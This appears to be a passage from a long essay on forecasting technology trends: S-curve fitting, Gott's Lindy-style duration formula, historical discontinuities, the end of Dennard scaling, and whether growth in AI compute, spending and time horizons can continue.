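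S-curve forecasts are much less certain before growth starts to slow, as solar and wind power show. The thesis finds solar power's growth still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, and puts solar at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. Wind power's growth seems to have started slowing, and its range is proportionally much narrower, from 12% to 63%. Wagenvoort and colleagues expect solar panels to supply between 18 and 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, a 16-fold range, and wind turbines between 4 and 17 trillion, about a fourfold range.

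The uncertainty about solar power is very large for 2050 but much smaller in the near term. On the asymmetric curve, if solar power is now at 2.2% of its ceiling, extending the original exponential for two more doublings would give a forecast about 18% too high. If it is at 14% of its ceiling, the forecast would be 67% too high, which is a serious error but far smaller than a factor of 16.

### Forecasts of a bend that did not come

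Forecasters have often wrongly expected growth to level off. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (sigmoids are S-curves) collects some embarrassing examples. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that annual additions of solar capacity would stop growing, but they kept growing. Reviews that Wagenvoort cites found that scenarios for solar power were often too low by a factor of 10 to 20.

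Total capacity reaches its inflection point when yearly additions stop growing, so these outlooks placed that point at about the date of publication. This is much the same error as fitting an S-curve too early. Wagenvoort suggests that the bias in fitted ceilings helps explain such errors. That may be right for forecasters who fit S-curves, but the agency builds its outlooks mainly from assumptions about policies, costs and demand. Its errors are better evidence that people expect growth to slow too soon than that the statistical bias matters in practice.

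*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also cites the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Births per woman can't fall below zero, so the decline must end, and the UN kept projecting that it was about to slow. In many countries it continued at the same pace. South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's had not. Fertility is not a technology, and it was falling rather than growing exponentially, but the forecasting problem is the same because knowing that a limit existed did not help anyone predict when the trend would slow.

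Alexander chose these cases to make a point, along with an S-curve fitted to AI data in early 2026 that the next model soon exceeded. They don't show how often forecasters predict a slowdown too early, because nobody seems to have counted the times they predicted one correctly.

### A record that did level off

Air speed is the best-known example of an exponential trend that levelled off. In November 1945 a Gloster Meteor, an early British jet, set an official record of about 975 km/h. By May 1965 a Lockheed YF-12 had raised it to about 3,330 km/h, an average increase of 6.5% a year. At that rate the record would have reached about 6,700 km/h by July 1976. Instead, an SR-71, a closely related aircraft, set a record of about 3,530 km/h that month, which still stands half a century later. Had the trend continued, the record would be more than 150,000 km/h by the end of 2026, several times the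 speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

A forecaster in 1965 who insisted that all exponentials end would have been right, and extrapolation would have been wrong by nearly a factor of two within eleven years. But the record rose by about 7% a year between late 1961 and 1965, slightly faster than its average since 1945, so the data showed no slowdown that could be used to fit an S-curve.

Physics did not impose this ceiling either. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached about 7,270 km/h. Its speed didn't count towards the record for aircraft that take off under their own power. Alexander points to the limits of existing engines and the lack of a reason to pay for better ones. A forecaster could have learned about both in 1965, but only by talking to engineers and looking at budgets.

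The solar outlooks and the air speed record therefore both support the conclusion that forecasters can't infer when growth will end from the fact that it must, and usually can't infer it from the early part of the curve either. Without that knowledge, they can still use Alexander's estimate that trends tend to continue for about as long as they have already lasted.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

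The air speed record also shows why some trends outlive the technologies behind them. Propeller aircraft reached their limit, and jets then raised the record further. Modis describes large S-curves as cascades of smaller ones. If each new generation of a technology has a much higher ceiling than the last and arrives at regular intervals, the overall trend can stay close to exponential for as long as new generations keep coming. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long made this argument about computing, where relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits.

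Suppose the first generation has a ceiling of 10 and reaches its inflection point in year 10. Each later generation has ten times the ceiling of the one before it and reaches its inflection point ten years later, and each initially doubles every two years. The table shows the sum of the curves for three generations and for four.

| Year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three generations | 9 | 90 | 607 | 1,080 | 1,109 |
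| Four generations | 9 | 100 | 910 | 6,080 | 10,806 |

Up to year 20, both totals grow about tenfold per decade and differ by no more than about 11%. By year 50 they differ by a factor of almost ten, and the whole difference comes from whether somebody developed a fourth generation.

This weakens the objection, because evidence that one generation is near its limit is not enough to show that the overall trend will slow. Modis gives a small example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Between March and July 2020, daily infections in most of the United States rose along one S-curve, levelled off and then rose along a second one to a higher plateau. An S-curve fitted to the first wave would have shown a convincing ceiling that was too low.

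But past successions do not guarantee another. Each generation of technology needs its own invention and somebody willing to pay for it, and the fact that transistors replaced vacuum tubes is weak evidence that anything will replace transistors. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the long exponentials, in which a successor arrived in time, and rarely hear of trends that stopped after the second generation.

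Stacked S-curves support short forecasts better than long ones, because a new generation usually exists well before it dominates. In the example with three generations, the third already contributes a third of the total in year 20, when it is at only 3% of its ceiling. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably extend the trend for several more years, even though the second generation was already halfway to its limit. To extend it again in year 30, the forecaster would need to find a fourth generation that was already growing. A working prototype would not be enough, since the X-15 was flying before the air speed record stalled and no successor ever broke that record.

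## How long a trend can be expected to last

Even a forecaster with no idea when a trend will end usually knows how long it has lasted. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander bases a default forecast on that duration alone.

1. The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist, for example, can estimate when an epidemic will slow from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.
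2. Nobody understands AI progress that well. Forecasters know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data.
3. Anyone who distrusts the existing models of AI progress should therefore treat the trend as a mystery, and assume that they are seeing it at a random moment in its life.
4. On that assumption, the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it has lasted so far.
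5. The current era of AI progress began in about 2019, so the median is another seven years, and the trend has a 22% chance of ending within two.

Alexander bases his view of the burden of proof on this default. He thinks someone who says that AI will never reach some alarming level, but has no model of AI progress, needs a reason for not using the default. Someone who does have a model should be able to say how fast they expect data centres and algorithms to improve.

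Alexander calls the default Lindy's law. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it in 1982 from an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's delicatessen.

### From a random moment to a probability

The formula behind the 22% comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. As Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Gott reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would last between a third and three times its current age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit. Gott published the general argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

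Let $t$ be the age of a trend and $T$ its eventual total lifetime. If the present is a random point in that lifetime, the fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $s$ more years if $T$ is at least $t + s$, which is the same as saying that $t/T$ is at most $t/(t+s)$. So

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years. The probability falls to one half when the additional time equals the trend's current age, so the median remaining life is seven years.

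The mean remaining lifetime is the area under the survival curve, $\int_0^\infty \frac{t}{t+s}\,ds$, which is infinite. Counting only the next 100 years would give a mean of 19 years, and counting only the next 1,000 would give 35. Alexander's phrase "on average" is therefore correct only if it refers to the median.

Saying that a trend will last "about as long again" can mean that either its mean or its median remaining life equals its age. Ord shows that both can't be true, and the two readings give quite different forecasts. Mandelbrot's version uses the mean, so a trend of age $t$ has a probability of $(t/(t+s))^2$ of lasting another $s$ years. The AI trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of only 2.9 years.

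### Is the present a random moment?

Alexander supports the random-moment assumption with a story about geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, seeing it erupt in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption would be no surprise. Monton and Kierland's *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006) uses a similar story to defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances an older process is more likely to have a long future. The geyser story supports that claim, but it doesn't favor $t/(t+s)$ over Mandelbrot's squared version, which also makes a long future more likely for older processes.

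Caves, a physicist, argues that the formula stops working as soon as someone learns the age. Suppose a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday. The formula gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. What matters is how long people live. If $\Pi(x)$ is the probability that a process of some kind lasts at least $x$ years, one that has reached age $t$ has a probability of

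$$\frac{\Pi(t+s)}{\Pi(t)}$$

of lasting $s$ more. This matches Gott's formula only if $\Pi(x)$ is proportional to $1/x$, which means that half of the processes that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. Caves's *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) reports that all six had died without reaching twice their age. Gott had argued in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his formula should work for a dog chosen at random.

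Gott also reports successful tests. His formula gives a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age, and 295 of 312 world leaders left office within that range. But the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom. Ord also shows that if we estimate in every year of a person's life that they will live as long again, half the estimates will be too low and half too high, however long people live. The estimates are far too low for children and far too high for the old, so this balance doesn't show that they are accurate.

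Gott would not apply the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Forecasters don't come across technology trends at random times either, because people start arguing about a trend once it has become striking or when it seems to be faltering. It isn't clear which way this biases the formula's estimates.

### A derivation without the random moment

A better justification starts from an unknown risk. Suppose a trend is equally likely to break in any year, but nobody knows how likely. If the yearly rate is $k$, the trend survives $t$ years with probability $e^{-kt}$. Ord treats every rate from 0 to some maximum $K$ as equally likely and averages over them:

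$$S(t) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}.$$

The approximation is good when $Kt$ is large. The chance of lasting $s$ more years, $S(t+s)/S(t)$, is then about $t/(t+s)$, which is Gott's formula again. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) recommend the same formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* for any event that has not happened during the period observed.

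On this account, each year that a trend continues is further evidence that its risk of breaking was low all along. The risk itself does not fall as the trend ages. This seems a more reasonable way to think about a technology than assuming that we are observing it at a random point in its history.

The questionable assumption is that the yearly risk of a trend ending stays constant, because a trend approaching a ceiling becomes more likely to bend each year. Ord's calculation can allow for a rising risk. If the yearly risk grows in proportion to the trend's age, the probability that a trend of age $t$ survives another $s$ years is $(t/(t+s))^2$, and the chance that the AI trend ends within two years is 40% instead of 22%.

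### When did the trend begin?

Alexander admits that the 2019 start date is somewhat arbitrary. Someone could instead start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet made a large advance in image recognition, or in 2024, when the growth of AI time horizons seems to have sped up. The table gives the chance that the trend continues from 2026.

| Start of the trend | 1 more year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
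|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 93% | 88% | 82% | 58% |
| 2019 | 88% | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 2019, counting one break in 2024 | 77% | 60% | 49% | 17% |
| 2024 | 67% | 50% | 40% | 17% |

The chance of a break within two years is one in eight with the earliest start date and one in two with the latest, and the formula has no rule for choosing the date. Start dates also often reflect when the data begin rather than when the growth began, which makes a trend look younger than it is.

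Alexander's own wording favours the latest date. The essay says that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since the last change. If 2024 brought a trend break, the current trend is two years old. Sevilla and Erdil offer a less drastic way to count an earlier break, which the third row of the table uses. With $n$ past breaks in $t$ years of observation, they put the chance of no further break in the next $s$ years at

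$$\left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^{n+1}.$$

The acceleration didn't end the trend if the claim is only that AI time horizons double at least every seven months, which has held since 2019. The claim that they double about every four months has held only since 2024, so a forecaster can't use the seven-year record of the slower pace to support it.

The acceleration also shows that a trend can end by speeding up. If the formula applies to any change in a trend's shape, its 22% chance of a break within two years includes speedups as well as slowdowns, so the chance of a slowdown in that time is lower than 22%.

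### Does anyone know nothing?

Ord says Gott's own derivation depends heavily on "knowing exactly nothing". Caves likewise accepts Gott's formula only when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale, and thinks this rarely happens with human institutions and creations.

In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson also found a logical problem with the formula. He considers two plays, one of which has been running longer than the other. Both have been running at once for exactly as long as the newer one has been running, so the formula gives "the newer play will still be on" and "both plays will still be on" the same probability. This implies that if the newer play survives, the older one is certain to survive too, which is absurd.

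The same problem arises with trends. For a 50-year-old trend in chips and a seven-year-old trend in AI, the formula gives the AI trend a 78% chance of lasting two more years, and gives the same chance to both trends lasting. If the two are independent, the unknown-risk approach can avoid this by applying the formula to each trend separately and multiplying the results, which gives 96% × 78%, or 75%. But the forecaster then has to know which trends are basic and whether they could fail together, so the forecast no longer starts from complete ignorance.

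Gott agrees that better information should replace the formula. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the formula gave a 95% chance that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served another 2,795.

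Judging by age alone is least reliable when something is new. Weatherson pointed out in July 2007 that the iPhone was three weeks old, so the formula gave it only an even chance of lasting another three weeks. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version performs badly in cases like this, where the observed period is short but there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula may also underestimate how long young technology trends will last. It gives a four-year-old trend only a 20% chance of reaching its twentieth year unbroken. Yet Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts improved when they used 16 years of data instead of four, which would be surprising if most cost trends broke that quickly.

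### How often technology trends have broken

Actual frequencies would be better than a formula. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, is a large attempt to collect them. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, chose measures related to each one and gathered historical data. They then extended the past trend to each new data point and expressed any excess in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and is now 800. It has made 100 years' progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. Finally, the researchers judged whether each jump stood out clearly from a well-defined trend.

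| Size of the jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and clear | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and clear | 14 | 12 |

Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, produced all 14 of the large, clear jumps. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

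This 0.1% is not comparable to the 12.5% chance that Gott's formula gives a seven-year-old trend of breaking within a year, because AI Impacts counted only upward jumps, and a trend can stall without one. For example, the Egyptians raised the record height of buildings to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI Impacts describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

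Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them very hard to find in a fast exponential trend. With a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is a factor of about 145,000. An AI model would have to beat the trend by that factor to count as even a moderate discontinuity, so AI progress could speed up or slow down a great deal without producing a discontinuity by this measure.

Changes in the growth rate are closer to what a forecaster needs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls the pattern across trends a quick observation that needs checking.

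The other 23 trends had no sharp change, whereas Gott's formula gives a ten-year-old trend only a 10% chance of reaching its hundredth year unbroken. This is weak evidence that breaks are rarer than the formula implies, because some of the records are very short and gradual slowdowns would not show up as sharp changes. The count also depends on which growth curve AI Impacts assumed. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to a superexponential curve.

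### One, three and ten years ahead

These frequencies are too rough to give a yearly risk that could replace the formula, so the formula remains a usable fallback for someone who has little else to go on. It gives a two-year-old trend a 67% chance of lasting at least one more year, a seven-year-old trend 88%, and a 40-year-old trend 98%. For three more years, the probabilities are 40%, 70% and 93%. For ten more years, they are 17%, 41% and 80%, so only the 40-year-old trend is more likely than not to continue that long. More generally, a trend has an 80% chance of lasting at least another quarter of its current age.

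A break in a trend does not always ruin a forecast. If a three-year forecast assumed that a quantity would double every 7 months, but the doubling time lengthened to 14 months for the last year, the final figure would be about 1.8 times too high. That is a serious error, but the quantity would still have grown nearly twentyfold, so the forecast would be much more accurate than one that assumed no growth.

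The burden of proof depends on how far away the alarming level is. If AI would reach it in three years at the present pace, the seven-year record gives a 70% chance that the trend lasts long enough, and Alexander is right that anyone who rules it out should explain why. If the level is ten years away, the chance is 41%, and anyone confident that the trend will last that long should explain why too. If the trend breaks before then, slower growth might still bring AI to that level later, and faster growth would bring it there sooner.

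Alexander asks sceptics either to model AI progress or to treat it as a black box, but they could also look at how long similar trends have lasted, as Gott did with earlier presidents. Monton and Kierland quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who gives similar advice to anyone without data, telling them to "go out and get some". They answer that data are sometimes hard to obtain, and that Gott's formula is still useful in the meantime.

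## When knowledge of the causes should override the curve

Sometimes a curve is still rising steadily when there is already a known reason for it to stop, such as a law of physics, a shortage or a limited budget. The forecaster then has to choose between extrapolating the curve and basing the forecast on its causes.

### Clock speeds and transistor counts

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why shrinking transistors made chips so much better. A switching transistor uses power of roughly

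$$P = CV^2f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (which sets how much charge it has to move), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, each transistor takes up half the area. They can then lower $C$ and $V$ by 30% and raise $f$ by 40%. The transistor uses about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4) in half the space, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

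This "Dennard scaling" failed in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could not keep reducing $V$. With $V$ fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation unless the clock stops speeding up.

Clock speeds had risen from 25 megahertz in Intel's 486 chip of 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in a Pentium 4 of late 2004, or about 38% a year. At that rate, desktop chips would have passed 2,000 gigahertz by 2024. The fastest one on sale that year reached 6.2. Transistor counts, meanwhile, kept rising. A Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and twenty years later Nvidia fitted 104 billion on one piece of silicon, a doubling about every two years. (That piece is roughly seven times as large, so density doubled only about every three years.)

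Both trends came from the same factories and had lasted more than 15 years when one stopped. The past data gave little indication of which would stop, but the physics did. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, on current trends, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as the surface of the sun by 2015. Yet the industry's roadmap that year still forecast clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010. The engineers who drew it up knew about the heat and seem to have assumed that someone would find a way around it, as someone always had.

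### Roadmaps and research effort

The roadmap helps explain why transistor counts did better. From the early 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint targets for future transistor sizes, and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet. Lens and chemical makers could see what they needed to have ready and when. Moore's law had become partly a schedule that companies spent more and more to meet.

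*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, it takes about 41 years to fall by a factor of 18.

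If productivity fell because each doubling made the next one harder, then with a constant number of researchers, growth would have followed the equation $dy/dt = ry^p$ with $p$ at about 0.8 instead of 1. Over forty years, density would have risen less than a thousandfold instead of a millionfold, and the next doubling would take about eight years. The straight line therefore depended on a workforce that grew by about 7% a year.

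Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so one more doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first one did. By that measure, researchers have become vastly more productive. The essay also argues that we shouldn't treat exponential growth as the baseline merely because the models are easy to write down. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but anyone extrapolating the percentage growth rate still has to ask whether the inputs can keep growing. The same question applies beyond chips, since What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes the same rise in the research needed for further progress across varied fields.

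### How fast AI's inputs are growing

An industry can increase its research staff by 7% a year for a long time, but the inputs to AI are growing much faster. The growth rates below all come from Epoch AI. Half are in *Trends in AI* (2026). The spending of individual companies is in *Our latest work*, the data-centre record is in *AI data centers*, and the cloud companies' investment is in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

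| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5× | 5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 8 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3× | 10 months |
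| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar | 1.5× | 20 months |

These rates can't all continue. Training compute has been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which is possible only while each training run uses a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put that share at about 2.5% in 2025. If it doubles every year, it will reach 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030, leaving little room for further growth. Companies also need chips to serve their customers and run experiments, so the fivefold growth in training compute will probably slow before then.

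Training compute has also grown unusually fast, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) compared this rate with the peak growth of other technologies. The number of mobile phones doubled every year from 1980 to 1987, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015, but neither period lasted a decade.

### The limits one at a time

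*AI in 2030* uses extrapolation as its baseline, then looks for reasons to abandon it. If the trend in training compute continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025.

One possible obstacle is a shortage of training data. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. People have published an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of text, and training runs could use all of it before 2030. Epoch AI expects images, video and model-generated text to fill the gap. In early 2024 OpenAI was already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. It is still unclear how widely models can learn from such text, but training on it seems to work where a computer can check the answers.

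Electricity is another obstacle. The largest training runs of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, which only the biggest power stations can produce. Developers can spread a run over several sites or generate their own power with gas, solar and batteries. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* concluded that power was unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. The 2024 study had projected that power would be the first constraint, followed by the capacity to make chips.

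So far, chips look like the tighter constraint. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and in November demand still exceeded supply. The record for the largest data centre has kept doubling every ten months, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years, so waiting for grid connections has not stopped the largest projects, though it may be delaying others. Shortages of memory, or of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, would reduce the number of finished chips. Total sales of AI computing power are still growing 2.5-fold a year, so any such shortages have limited growth without ending it. But that is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, and it can't support fivefold growth in training compute for long.

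*AI in 2030* concludes that developers can probably overcome each obstacle, but they are less likely to overcome all of them. If they had an 85% chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, they would have only a 52% chance of overcoming all four. In practice the obstacles aren't independent, because money helps with all of them.

### When spending runs into world output

Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending grows by 70% a year and world output by 5% a year in money terms, the share multiplies by 1.7/1.05, or 1.62, every year. The time it takes to go from a share of $s_0$ to a share of $s$ is then

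$$n = \frac{\ln(s/s_0)}{\ln 1.62} \text{ years}.$$

The table shows the first year in which spending would exceed various shares of world output, assuming that world output is $115 trillion in 2026. The middle column assumes that the world's AI computing power has to grow fourfold a year and that spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. The last column assumes that the most expensive training run cost $1 billion in 2026. Doubling that figure would bring the dates forward by only about seven months.

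| Share of world output | All AI investment, growing 1.7× a year | All AI investment, growing 2.7× a year | One training run, growing 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 5% | 2030 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 20% | 2033 | 2031 | 2035 |

At the peak of Britain's railway boom in 1847, investors put roughly 7% of national income into railways, and the boom collapsed soon afterwards. On current trends, AI investment would reach a similar share of world output in about 2031. By around then, either spending growth will have slowed or AI will have begun to make the world economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes an economic model called GATE in which AI growth is explosive and over a fifth of output is reinvested in AI. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes as dubious GATE's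 result that investing $25 trillion immediately would be optimal.

*Compute scaling will slow down* argued in 2025 that growth would slow much earlier, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns from one step before paying for the next, so each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. On this argument, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2030.

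The mechanism is plausible, but the slowdown hasn't appeared yet. When Epoch AI published the argument, OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, OpenAI's was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Much of this growth came from taking a larger share of existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the industry can build.

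### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect of slower compute growth on METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments using compute $E$. A positive $\beta$ means each percentage improvement in efficiency is harder to find than the last, and $\lambda$ sets how much running more experiments helps.

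The growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. For it to stay constant, the fall in $A^{-\beta}$ has to cancel the rise in $E^{\lambda}$, so $A$ must grow at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. Algorithmic progress in this model is therefore a by-product of growing compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the total, and $F$ is a power law, then

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = c \times \text{growth rate of total compute},$$

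where $c$ is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling, a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than if the trend continued. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed to reach 80% would have to happen after compute growth slows.

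We can't tell from the historical data whether compute causes the growth in time horizons. OpenAI's compute and its time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, and any two quantities that do so will rise together whether or not one causes the other. Sahal noticed the same problem with costs, where forecasts based on production matched forecasts based on time. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. However, the growth levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive.

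They also assume that research is limited by compute rather than labour. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, and this extra labour matters more than extra experiments, capabilities could keep growing quickly after growth in compute slows. Their dates are best read as an estimate of the delay if AI labour doesn't make up for the slowdown in compute.

### When one driver replaces another

Narayanan and colleagues gave their warning about training data late in 2024, and capabilities then improved faster. OpenAI had released the first "reasoning" models that September. Companies train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to *Trends in AI*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

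Some forecasters see a general pattern in which sceptics correctly say that whatever is driving a curve will run out, but then something else takes over. The people who extended the curve turn out to be right, often for reasons they could not have given. These forecasters suggest that any visible driver is only part of the cause. Demand and money lie behind it, and they push people to find another method when the first stops working. A known obstacle is also much easier to imagine than an invention that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters who reason from obstacles tend to overrate them.

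As with stacked S-curves, nothing guarantees that a replacement will arrive on time, and the flat stretch before it can be any length. AI research went through two "winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest collapsed. Defenders of extrapolation reply that the winters are hard to see in the playing strength of chess programs, which kept improving. That is true of chess, but those programs benefited from ever faster chips, so their progress is weak evidence about the parts of AI that stalled.

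It also matters which curves we count. World population was growing by about 2% a year in 1965, when it stood at 3.3 billion. At that rate it would now be about 11 billion, but it is a little over 8 billion. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine, as some had predicted. Anyone who extended Spain's pre-crisis economic growth in 2009 would also have been badly wrong about the next decade. Nobody seems to have counted how often a new driver of growth appears in time to keep a trend going.

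Even when a new technology successfully replaces one that has reached its limits, the particular quantity someone is forecasting may not keep to its earlier trend. When clock speeds stalled, chipmakers put several processors on each chip, and specialised chips later did thousands of calculations in parallel. Computing kept getting cheaper for tasks that could use these chips. But single-processor speed, which rose by about 50% a year until 2003, was rising by only a few per cent a year by the late 2010s. A replacement is more likely to sustain growth in a broad measure such as computing per dollar than in a narrow one such as clock speed.

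Longer forecasts also depend on more replacements. Suppose that each driver lasts five years and has an 80% chance of being replaced in time. A two-year forecast depends on at most one replacement, while a fifteen-year forecast depends on three, and the chance that all three happen in time is only 51%.

Clock speed in 2004 is a good example of when to override the curve. The quantity was narrow, engineers could calculate when the heat would become unmanageable, and nobody had a working substitute for lowering voltages. Growth in AI spending after about 2030 is a similar case, because nothing can replace money in a forecast of spending, and arithmetic gives a rough date for the slowdown. A spending slowdown should also reduce the growth of AI capability, but capability is a much broader quantity, so there is less reason to predict a plateau. A capability forecast for 2028 needs only a small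 adjustment.

### A prediction about reinforcement learning

An argument from early 2026 shows how hard it is to apply this reasoning to AI. *METR Time Horizons* found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that the faster growth would fade in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of each company's training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly at little cost. Once it made up a large part, it could grow only as fast as the total. For example, if its share began at 1% and rose tenfold each year, it would reach 100% after two years.

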